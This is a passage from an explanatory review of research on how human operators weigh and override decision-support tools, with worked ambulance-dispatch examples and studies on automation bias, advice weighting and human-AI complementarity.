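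*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes a display that MIT researchers built for a single operator supervising several unmanned vehicles. The vehicles search an area, track the targets they find and attack hostile ones. The display, called the Schedule Comparison Tool, shows three shapes side by side. The outer two represent the current schedule and the planner's latest proposal, and the middle one represents a working copy that the operator can change. Colour fills each shape according to how much area the vehicles would search under that schedule and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out.

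If the proposal leaves out a task that the operator wants, the operator drags it into the middle of the screen. The planner tries to build a new schedule around it, and the working copy changes to show the effect on everything else. If there is too little time or fuel, or more important tasks take precedence, the task moves back out. The operator can then accept the proposal or the working copy, or keep the current schedule.

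This design applies the same measures to every schedule and makes the differences easy to see, but it is less useful for questioning the planner's assumptions. On the measure of area searched, for example, the fullest shape counts as the best plan even if the operator suspects that the targets are all in one corner. To act on that suspicion, the operator has to create a new search task on a separate map.

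*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports an experiment in which a lit button and a sound told operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds that a new plan was ready. Only 9 of the 31 participants consistently followed the instruction to look at the new plan when prompted. These nine still changed the proposed schedule about a third of the time. The other 22 largely ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time.

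Operators who ignored the prompts and kept replanning rapidly on their own had a higher workload, and their vehicles performed worse. Skill or attitude could explain part of this difference, because operators chose for themselves whether to follow the prompts. Those who cooperated with the planner tended to have more experience of video games, and poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft. The difference therefore does not establish that comparing plans at the right moments improves results. The finding that most people did not use the display as instructed is better supported, and it is a serious problem for any safeguard that depends on operators stopping to compare.

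A later experiment, reported in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds, or to turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three sessions, in which the dial started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The intervals they used over a session averaged about 65, 70 and 102 seconds respectively. Sessions that started with more frequent prompts had significantly worse results.

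Clare and colleagues describe this as a framing effect, and it looks like anchoring on the starting value. But much of it may be inertia, since 12 of the 29 operators never touched the dial when it started at 30 seconds, and 13 never touched it when it started at 45. Either way, the designer's initial setting had a lasting influence on how often operators compared plans, even though they could change it.

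### When the suggestion confirms what the operator thinks

Agreement between the operator and the tool also carries a risk. People tend to accept information that fits what they already believe and discount information that doesn't, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. An operator with this bias will use the tool's suggestion as support for their own plan rather than as a check on it.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, looked for this tendency in 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to wait for the suspects while helping to seal off the area, and the officers then chose between them. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place an experienced officer would choose. Cash-machine robbers, for instance,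 usually escape by motorway in a fast car, so an officer would expect to wait near the motorway. The system recommended the expected or the unexpected place at random, sometimes with a one-sentence explanation.

The officers completed 294 of these scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, trust averaged 5.26 when the system recommended the expected place and 4.73 when it recommended the other place. With an explanation, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Overall, officers trusted a recommendation 0.38 points more when it fitted professional experience, a statistically significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect.

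Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already think. The data support a weaker claim, since even the unexpected recommendations scored well above the middle of the trust scale. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer would follow a recommendation by about 28%, so a gain of 0.38 points would raise those odds by only about 10%.

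The experiment also did not record what each officer would have chosen alone. The researchers had included a group that received no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it did not help to test their hypotheses. Because the scenarios had no established right answer, we cannot tell from the results whether officers were right to be more sceptical of the unexpected place. If officers have learned from years of experience that robbers take the motorway, it is sensible for them to be somewhat sceptical of a system that recommends going elsewhere.

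*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a later experiment on predictive policing, also found that explanations did not help. Participants judged a system's predictions of crime hotspots with different kinds of explanation. They often fell into confirmation bias, and no kind of explanation led them to trust the system appropriately. Only 12 of the 192 participants were experts, so the result is better evidence about the general public than about police officers.

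Following advice because it confirms a belief is more troubling when the belief is a prejudice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term *selective adherence* for a tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype. In their first two studies, ordinary citizens received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Those who believed it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, so the studies found no sign of automation bias in that sense.

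The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. With both kinds of adviser, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The tool's prediction gave them a respectable reason to act on a prejudice they already held.

The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the earlier studies used citizens, so the change of participants could also explain the difference. Selective adherence among working officials is therefore a real possibility that has not been established.

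How much a tool's agreement should reassure an operator depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an officer and a tool each pick the right one of two escape routes 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the tool has learned from the officers' own past decisions and makes exactly the same mistakes, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time. The officer sees a matching recommendation in both cases, but it should raise their confidence only in the first.

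This limits which errors a person in the loop can correct. Selten and colleagues point out that officers may catch a tool's errors when these clash with their experience, but will probably miss errors that match their own biases. If designers manage to remove a bias from a tool, an officer who has that bias will be least inclined to trust the tool when the officer is wrong, since its suggestions differ most from the officer's own judgement in those cases.

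The dispatcher was lucky to disagree with the tool about the North. If the tool had used the same out-of-date information as the dispatcher, both would have forecast 3 calls there instead of the 6 that came, and the dispatcher would have had no reason to phone anyone.

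## How two plans are merged

The dispatcher has two plans for the evening's 8 ambulances. The tool's plan splits them 4, 2 and 2, and the dispatcher's own plan splits them 2, 1 and 5. Only one plan can be used, and there are four ways to arrive at it: choosing one of the two, averaging them, editing the tool's suggestion, or correcting the tool's inputs and running it again.

The table shows the number of calls per ambulance that each method would have produced, given the 6, 3 and 7 calls that came.

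| Method | Ambulances sent | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tool's plan | 4, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Choose the dispatcher's plan | 2, 1, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Average the two plans | 3, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Edit the suggestion by moving one ambulance from the Centre to the South | 4, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Add the festival's 4 calls to the tool's forecast and run it again | 3, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

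Choosing either plan leaves at least one district badly short. Averaging the two gives 3, 1.5 and 3.5 ambulances, which the dispatcher must round to whole numbers. Rounding to 3, 2 and 3 gives a worst load of about 2.3 calls per ambulance, which is better than either plan, but rounding to 3, 1 and 4 would leave one ambulance to handle all 3 calls in the Centre, which is no better than the dispatcher's own plan.

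The result of editing depends on which district loses an ambulance. Taking it from the Centre gives a worst load of 3, while taking it from the North gives loads of 3, 2 and 3 again.

Adding the festival's 4 calls makes the tool's forecast 6, 3 and 7. Dividing the ambulances in those proportions gives 3, 1.5 and 3.5, the same unrounded plan as the average. The tool rounds this to 3, 2 and 3. No other plan does as well, because getting every district below 2.3 calls per ambulance would take 9 ambulances.

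Averaging the two plans and correcting the forecast lead to the same plan, but give the dispatcher different reasons for it. If a supervisor asks why the South has 3 ambulances, a dispatcher who averaged can only answer that 3 is roughly halfway between 2 and 5. A dispatcher who corrected the forecast can answer that the festival should add 4 calls. Someone can check that estimate before the festival by ringing the organisers, and afterwards by counting the calls.

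Correcting the inputs works well here because the dispatcher corrects only one of them. If they had replaced the whole forecast with their own figures of 3, 2 and 7, the tool would have returned 2, 2 and 4, and the North would again have had 3 calls per ambulance. The festival gives them a specific reason to change the South's figure, but not the North's.

### When averaging works

Averaging the plans worked because their errors were in opposite directions. Compared with the exact split of 3, 1.5 and 3.5, the tool sent 1 ambulance too many to the North, half an ambulance too many to the Centre and 1.5 too few to the South. The dispatcher's errors were equal and opposite, so the two sets cancelled out. The example was chosen to make them cancel exactly, but some cancellation is common when resources are fixed, since anyone who sends too few ambulances to one district must send too many somewhere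 else.

The errors in the forecasts behind the plans do not cancel in this way, because both forecasts were too low in total. Averaging the forecasts gives 4.5, 2.5 and 5, which is too low in every district.

Averaging two estimates can greatly reduce the error, as in a sample question from an experiment by Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, one person estimates 1905 and an adviser estimates 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the estimates miss by 36 and 39 years, but their average misses by only a year and a half.

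If the adviser had said 1925, both estimates would have been too late. Their average, 1915, would be off by 46 years, worse than the person's own estimate but better than the adviser's. The average's error equals the mean of the two errors when both estimates err in the same direction, and is smaller than that mean when the truth lies between them. Averaging is therefore a safe choice for someone who cannot tell which estimate is better, though the better estimate alone can still be more accurate.

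Averaging does not work for plans that cannot be divided. If the pilot wants to pass north of a storm and the computer suggests passing south of it, the average route goes through the storm. The same is true of the landing order on an aircraft carrier, or of a single checkpoint that has to stand on one road or another.

Operators may still be able to correct the inputs to such plans by averaging the estimates behind them. For example, the pilot and the computer could each estimate how far the storm will drift in the next hour. The pilot could then average the two figures, work out how much room each route would have, and pick one route.

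Averaging estimates can also go wrong when forecasters disagree about whether something will happen at all. If one expects 3 calls because the festival is off and another expects 7 because it is on, planning for 5 fits neither case. Phoning to check whether the festival is on would be more useful than averaging.

### How much weight to give the tool

An average gives each side half the weight, but an operator can settle anywhere between the two figures. Researchers describe the result with the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the operator's first estimate to the tool's that the final decision covers:

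weight of advice = (final − own) / (tool − own).

For the South, the dispatcher's own figure was 5 ambulances, the tool's was 2 and the final figure was 3. The weight of advice is (3 − 5) / (2 − 5), or 0.67. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure. The weight is negative if the operator moves away from the tool's figure, and undefined if the two figures were the same to begin with.

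The measure shows how far someone moved, but not why. A dispatcher who compromised between the two plans and one who corrected the tool's forecast would both score 0.67 in the South. The measure also doesn't show whether moving was right, which is why Raees and Papangelis excluded from their review experiments that measured only how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer.

The best weight depends on how accurate each side is and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that neither the operator nor the tool is biased, so that each is too high about as much as too low. Let s_h be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the operator's errors and s_t that of the tool's. Let r be the correlation between the errors. It is 1 if they always rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one side tends to be too high when the other is too low.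 The weight on the tool that makes the expected squared error smallest is

(s_h² − r·s_h·s_t) / (s_h² + s_t² − 2r·s_h·s_t).

Bates and Granger published this result in 1969 for combining economic forecasts. The table applies it to an operator who is typically wrong by 4 calls and a tool that is typically wrong by 2.

| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the tool | Typical error of the merged forecast |
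|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |

If an operator's errors are unrelated to the tool's and typically twice as large, the operator's estimate should still get a fifth of the weight. The benefit is modest. If the tool's typical error is 2, combining the two estimates reduces it to 1.8. The benefit is much larger if the operator tends to err in the opposite direction from the tool.

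At a correlation of 0.5, the operator's forecast should get no weight. With these error sizes, that correlation would arise if the operator took the tool's forecast and added unrelated mistakes. For example, a dispatcher who repeats the tool's past suggestions imperfectly from memory would seem to offer a second opinion but would add no information to the tool's forecast.

At still higher correlations, the formula gives the tool's figure a weight above 1, so in theory the dispatcher should move past that figure, away from their own. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this happens whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. Acting on this would be unwise without very good records of both the dispatcher's and the tool's errors.

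If the errors are independent, an equally weighted average has a typical error of 2.2, so this operator would do better to accept the tool's forecast unchanged. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) calculate in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that, for independent errors, averaging beats choosing the better estimate until one side's squared error is three times the other's, which means errors about 1.7 times as large. This operator's squared error is four times the tool's.

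Operators rarely know any of the three numbers in the formula, and guessing them wrong can add more error than the formula removes. Bednarik and Schultze model a person who overrates their own accuracy relative to an adviser's. If our operator misjudges the ratio of squared errors by a factor of three in their own favour, they will give the tool a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8. The merged forecast then has a typical error of about 2.1, slightly worse than the tool alone. Across a wide range of such misjudgements, Bednarik and Schultze still find weighting better than averaging, and especially better than choosing. Even a badly weighted mix keeps some of the better estimate, which is lost completely when someone chooses the wrong one.

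An organisation could estimate the weight from its records instead of leaving it to the operator's judgement. Forecasters have tried this for decades, and plain averages often beat the weights estimated to be optimal. Claeskens and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty in weights estimated from limited data, which adds to the error of the merged forecast. In the example with unrelated errors, if the estimated weight is correct on average but varies by about 0.2 around 0.8, independently of the forecasts, merging loses its whole advantage over using the tool alone.

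The correlation is especially hard to estimate. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, methods that ignored correlations generally did better than those that tried to account for them. Bates and Granger themselves suggested weighting each forecast by its past accuracy alone. An ambulance service that logs both the dispatcher's and the tool's forecasts could do this fairly easily, but it would still give too much weight to a dispatcher who copies the tool.

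### What people do with advice

Most people give advice less weight than it deserves, at least when it comes from someone as well informed as they are. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting. Their participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Advisers also lost a good reputation with them more easily than they gained one.

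The Suez Canal question comes from Yaniv's later experiment, in which 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw another student's estimate, picked at random, and could revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy. Since the advisers were their peers, a weight of about 0.5 would have been sensible, but the average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. On the Suez question, a weight of 0.27 would move an estimate of 1905 only to 1885.

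Discounting advice does fairly little harm when the adviser is as accurate as the operator. If their errors are independent, giving the advice a steady weight of 0.27 still achieves about three quarters of the improvement that averaging would bring. The harm is far greater when the adviser is more accurate than the operator. For the operator who is typically wrong by 4 calls and has a tool that is typically wrong by 2, a weight of 0.27 produces a typical error of 3.0.

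Yaniv also found that people discounted advice more the further it was from their own opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discounted it more. This could be sensible, since a very different figure may well be wrong and an expert needs less help. For a dispatcher, though, a large disagreement can mean that the tool is missing the festival or that the dispatcher is wrong about the North. Discounting the tool corrects for the missing festival but makes the error about the North worse.

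An average weight of 0.27 can arise without people typically moving 27% of the way, for example if they ignore the advice in 73 cases out of 100 and adopt it completely in the other 27. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people often do choose in this way. In Bednarik and Schultze's summary of the data from four experiments, people chose one estimate outright in close to half of the cases and took a plain average in about a fifth. In the rest they presumably used some other mixture.

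Soll and Larrick's analysis favours averaging over choosing in most situations, except when one side is clearly better and people can tell which. A deployment tool with a good record may well be such an exception, so not every dispatcher should be told to average their judgement with the tool's. The case for averaging is strongest when the operator and the tool are about equally accurate, or when nobody has tracked their accuracy.

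It is still unclear why people discount advice. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's. This would apply especially to a tool that displays only "4, 2, 2". *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested that explanation against a simpler one, that people think too highly of their own judgement, and found that neither fully accounted for the results. In the same experiment, people who often ignored advice when revising their own estimates were content to average other people's estimates.

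Having an opinion of their own seems to make people worse at weighing the opinions of others. Yaniv et al. (2012) found that people who could not first form their own estimate weighted others' opinions more evenly and were more accurate. In decision support, however, an operator who forms no plan has nothing to compare with the system's suggestion and may overlook information that only they have.

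Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The average weight in their research was about 0.45, which would be nearly right for a tool as accurate as its user but too low for one twice as accurate.

Professionals can under-use a tool as well. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own. In a later study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) traced this kind of under-use more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to a low opinion of the AI. If that holds for dispatchers, showing them how accurate they are will help more than publishing the tool's accuracy.

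The radiologists also made the mistake of ignoring the overlap between their information and the AI's. Amin and colleagues call this *correlation neglect* and show in a mathematical model that it leads people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the South usually produces 3 calls. The dispatcher hears that the evening will be hot and raises their estimate to 5. The tool uses the same weather forecast and also predicts 5. The dispatcher mistakes this for independent confirmation that the evening will be unusually busy and raises their estimate to 6.

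In the model, double counting can make a weak tool worse than no tool when the overlap is moderate, even though the tool adds some new information. If the overlap is small, the tool helps despite the double counting. Correlation neglect and discounting can partly offset each other, because a dispatcher who gives the tool too little weight also gives too little weight to the evidence it repeats.

### Pathologists and a 10-second countdown

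Much of the research on advice uses students and trivia. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, instead tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

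The AI helped overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. In their final estimates, participants gave the AI a weight of about 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of about 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a countdown and 0.48 with one.

Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants became wrong or right after seeing the AI's estimate. A common kind of DNA test requires a tumour share of at least 25%, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of that threshold as the true share. In 38 cases, a participant who had been correct alone became wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a correct one after seeing a correct AI estimate in 29 cases.

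The reported automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 cases as a share of all 560 judgements made with the AI, including those in which the participant was initially wrong or the AI was right. The rate must be higher among initially correct judgements that were followed by wrong advice.

A pathologist can also overturn their own judgement without blindly trusting the AI. Suppose the pathologist estimates 20%, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. If the truth is 22%, this counts as automation bias, even though the pathologist gave the AI's estimate no more weight than their own. Averaging is a reasonable way to merge two percentages, but it can put a patient on the wrong side of a decision threshold.

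This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points compared with 19. With so few cases, this only hints that time pressure makes bad advice more harmful. The finding that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure is based on much more data and was statistically significant. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less.

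The design probably exaggerates the AI's influence. Nobody judged the images a second time without the AI, so we do not know how much the participants would have changed their minds anyway. When the AI was accurate, even someone who ignored it and made a fresh estimate would tend to land closer to its figure than they had the first time, because both estimates would be based on the same tissue. Some of the 38 overturned and 29 corrected judgements may be due to ordinary inconsistency.

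### Using private information

Giving the system's suggestions the same weight in every case, however well chosen, is a poor way to use private information, because the operator has such information only in some cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that people used a near-constant weight, a pattern it calls *naïve advice-weighting*. In the paper's first experiment, in which people predicted demand for 20 products, this raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

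A dispatcher who always averages the two forecasts makes this mistake. On the night of the festival, they would predict 5 calls in the South, halfway between the tool's 3 and their own 7, and so count only half of the festival's 4 calls. In the North, they would predict 4.5, halfway between the tool's exact 6 and their own outdated 3. A better rule is to accept the tool's forecast for the North and add all 4 festival calls to its forecast for the South.

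The third experiment in the same research comes close to testing that rule. The researchers steered people away from weighted averages and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for private information, which cut prediction errors by 34%. This is the best evidence here for correcting the tool's forecast rather than averaging. However, the participants were predicting product demand online, and the experimenters had determined which information was private, whereas a dispatcher has to work that out alone.

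Telling people which information the algorithm used also helped. In the second experiment, it reduced errors by 25%, even though people still couldn't see how the algorithm worked. A dispatcher would need a similar list to know whether the festival is private information. If the tool already reads the city's events calendar, its forecast for the South will be 7, and adding 4 calls for the festival would raise it to 11. The tool would then move ambulances from the North or the Centre to cover calls that had been counted twice, and on the evening in the example, one of those districts would have had 3 calls per ambulance.

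## Whether operator and tool together do better than either alone

On the evening of the festival, the best merged plan left the busiest district less stretched than either the tool's plan or the dispatcher's own would have. This is an example of *complementarity*, in which the operator and the tool together do better than either alone.

Many evaluations test only whether people do better with a tool than without it, which is much easier to achieve than doing better than both the person and the tool alone. Suppose an operator is right in 60% of cases and a tool in 90%. If the operator tosses a coin each time to decide whether to copy the tool, they will be right 75% of the time. That is 15 percentage points better than the operator alone, but 15 points worse than the tool alone. The easier test still makes sense where the tool can't be allowed to act alone for legal or safety reasons.

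The same tool can look good on one of the two tests and bad on the other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an example, an experiment in which participants saw an AI's prediction and then gave the final answer.

| Correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
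| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI helped people more with the hotel reviews (14 points) than with the birds (9 points), but only the bird task showed complementarity. On the reviews, people would have done better to accept every prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The participants may also have had little to contribute on the reviews, since their 55% accuracy without the AI is barely better than guessing if half the reviews are fake.

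### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

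The loss came from decision tasks (−0.27), in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Creation tasks, such as writing text, showed a gain of 0.19. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting a deployment suggestion is clearly a decision task, while drafting a plan with a tool's help involves both deciding and creating.

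Which of the two was better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results apply directly to human-in-the-loop arrangements. However, the results varied so widely that the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool.

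Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative and is old by the standards of 2026. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons, fewer than one in ten, could test for complementarity, because the other experiments did not measure the AI alone.

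Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison is between separate experiments, and some other difference between them could explain it. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The new analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids. Many deployment tools that forecast calls or optimise schedules are closer to those than to a chatbot, so the older analysis may be the better guide to them.

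People and generative AI can do better together than either alone when they make different mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players teamed up with AI agents. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI agents, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either people or AI alone, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a right answer that neither side had started with. The question writers had deliberately made each side's strengths cover the other's weaknesses, so ordinary work may offer fewer such opportunities. When one AI agent gave the same wrong answer as the players and the other gave the correct one, the players failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

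### When an override helps

An operator can be much less accurate than a tool and still improve its results. Suppose the tool answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the operator overrides 100 of its answers. The number of correct answers rises to 920 if 60 of those 100 were wrong, but falls to 840 if only 20 were. On yes-or-no questions, overrides help only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong. An operator who rejected this tool's answers at random would be right about one time in ten.

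Many professionals who use a tool do no better than the tool would alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. A policy based on the average judge would therefore prevent useful overrides by the few judges who improve on the algorithm.

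Overrides are more likely to help when the operator has information the tool lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested this at a retailer of car spare parts. Merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool significantly reduced profitability overall. The merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were growing, but worse on mature and declining products. A likely reason is that growing products have short sales histories, which give the tool less data.

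At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets the discount on each product, and its price takes effect unless a category manager overrides it. The managers are therefore on the loop rather than in it, but their overrides raise the same question of whether person and algorithm do better together than either does alone. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test, made up of two experiments that blocked some of these overrides.

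The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and blocked only the overrides that the company's forecasts ranked in the bottom half. This raised profit on those products by 237%, a high percentage because they had been earning very little at the managers' prices. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides of every quality, which had no significant effect on profit overall. However, blocking the overrides that the forecasts ranked in the top half reduced profit.

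Zalando's managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it shows up in the data. But they always proposed the same discount in every country, while the algorithm priced each country separately. When they overrode the algorithm, they could therefore be right about a trend and still set a poor price in several countries. The dispatcher would run the same risk if they used their whole plan because they were right about the festival.

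### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

Some of the best evidence for overrides comes from child protection. Agencies receive more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate, so they must choose which families to send staff to. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool helps call workers decide by giving each report a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced it in 2016, a technical fault corrupted some of the tool's input data, often by replacing real values with zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

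De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the scores the tool should have shown and compared reports for which workers had seen similar scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The results of the visits supported the workers' judgement, as more than half of the families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

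Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, and clearly did so only at the top of the scale. The tool labelled the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They were less likely to investigate reports that had received this label by mistake, but still investigated 57% of them, compared with 66% of all reports with the label.

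The workers could catch errors because they heard the call and could look up the family's records directly. When the fault wiped a family's history from the tool's inputs, that history became private information, which the workers could still find in the county's database but the tool did not have. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started after the tool was introduced would do as well, but they could not test this with their data.

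*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised experiment involving 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator. For a random selection of families, they could also consult a score that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children in that group. The teams did not investigate more families overall, but they chose better which ones to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

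The teams' discussion notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's past, freed them to consider what had changed. They mentioned custody, siblings and recent events more often. The benefits did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores. They were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the tool would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that the tool helped the workers, but weaker evidence of complementarity. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more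 services to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Operators can also fail to benefit from a good tool because they ignore it. In Copenhagen, software monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. The dispatcher can then send a full emergency response and talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, showed or hid these alerts at random for 16 months. They analysed 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alerts and 90.5% without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the alerts did not make dispatchers any faster.

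This looks like under-reliance. The software had flagged all 654 calls, typically about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest, yet dispatchers who saw the alerts still missed 22 of 318 arrests. But 82% of the alerts in their group were false, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* adds that the software did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers had little basis for telling correct alerts from false ones.

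Across both groups, acting on every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances under lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That is only a 2.7% increase in such dispatches, which a service might well accept to save lives. But the choice depends on priorities, and a dispatcher who ignored a doubtful alert was not necessarily irrational.

The trial also had little chance of finding a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the trial's figures gives a plausible range for the alerts' effect on recognition, from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have helped somewhat even though the trial could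 not show it.

### Aversion to algorithms, and deference to them

Seeing a tool make mistakes can make people reluctant to use it, even when it is more accurate than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2018, they reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people will knowingly give up some accuracy for some control.

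An organisation may therefore do better with a tool that operators can adjust than with a more accurate one that they ignore, even if most adjustments make the forecasts slightly worse. Copenhagen's dispatchers, however, could only ignore an alert or send the full response.

However, professionals do not always hold an algorithm to a higher standard than a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of schoolwork marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making the 5 too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

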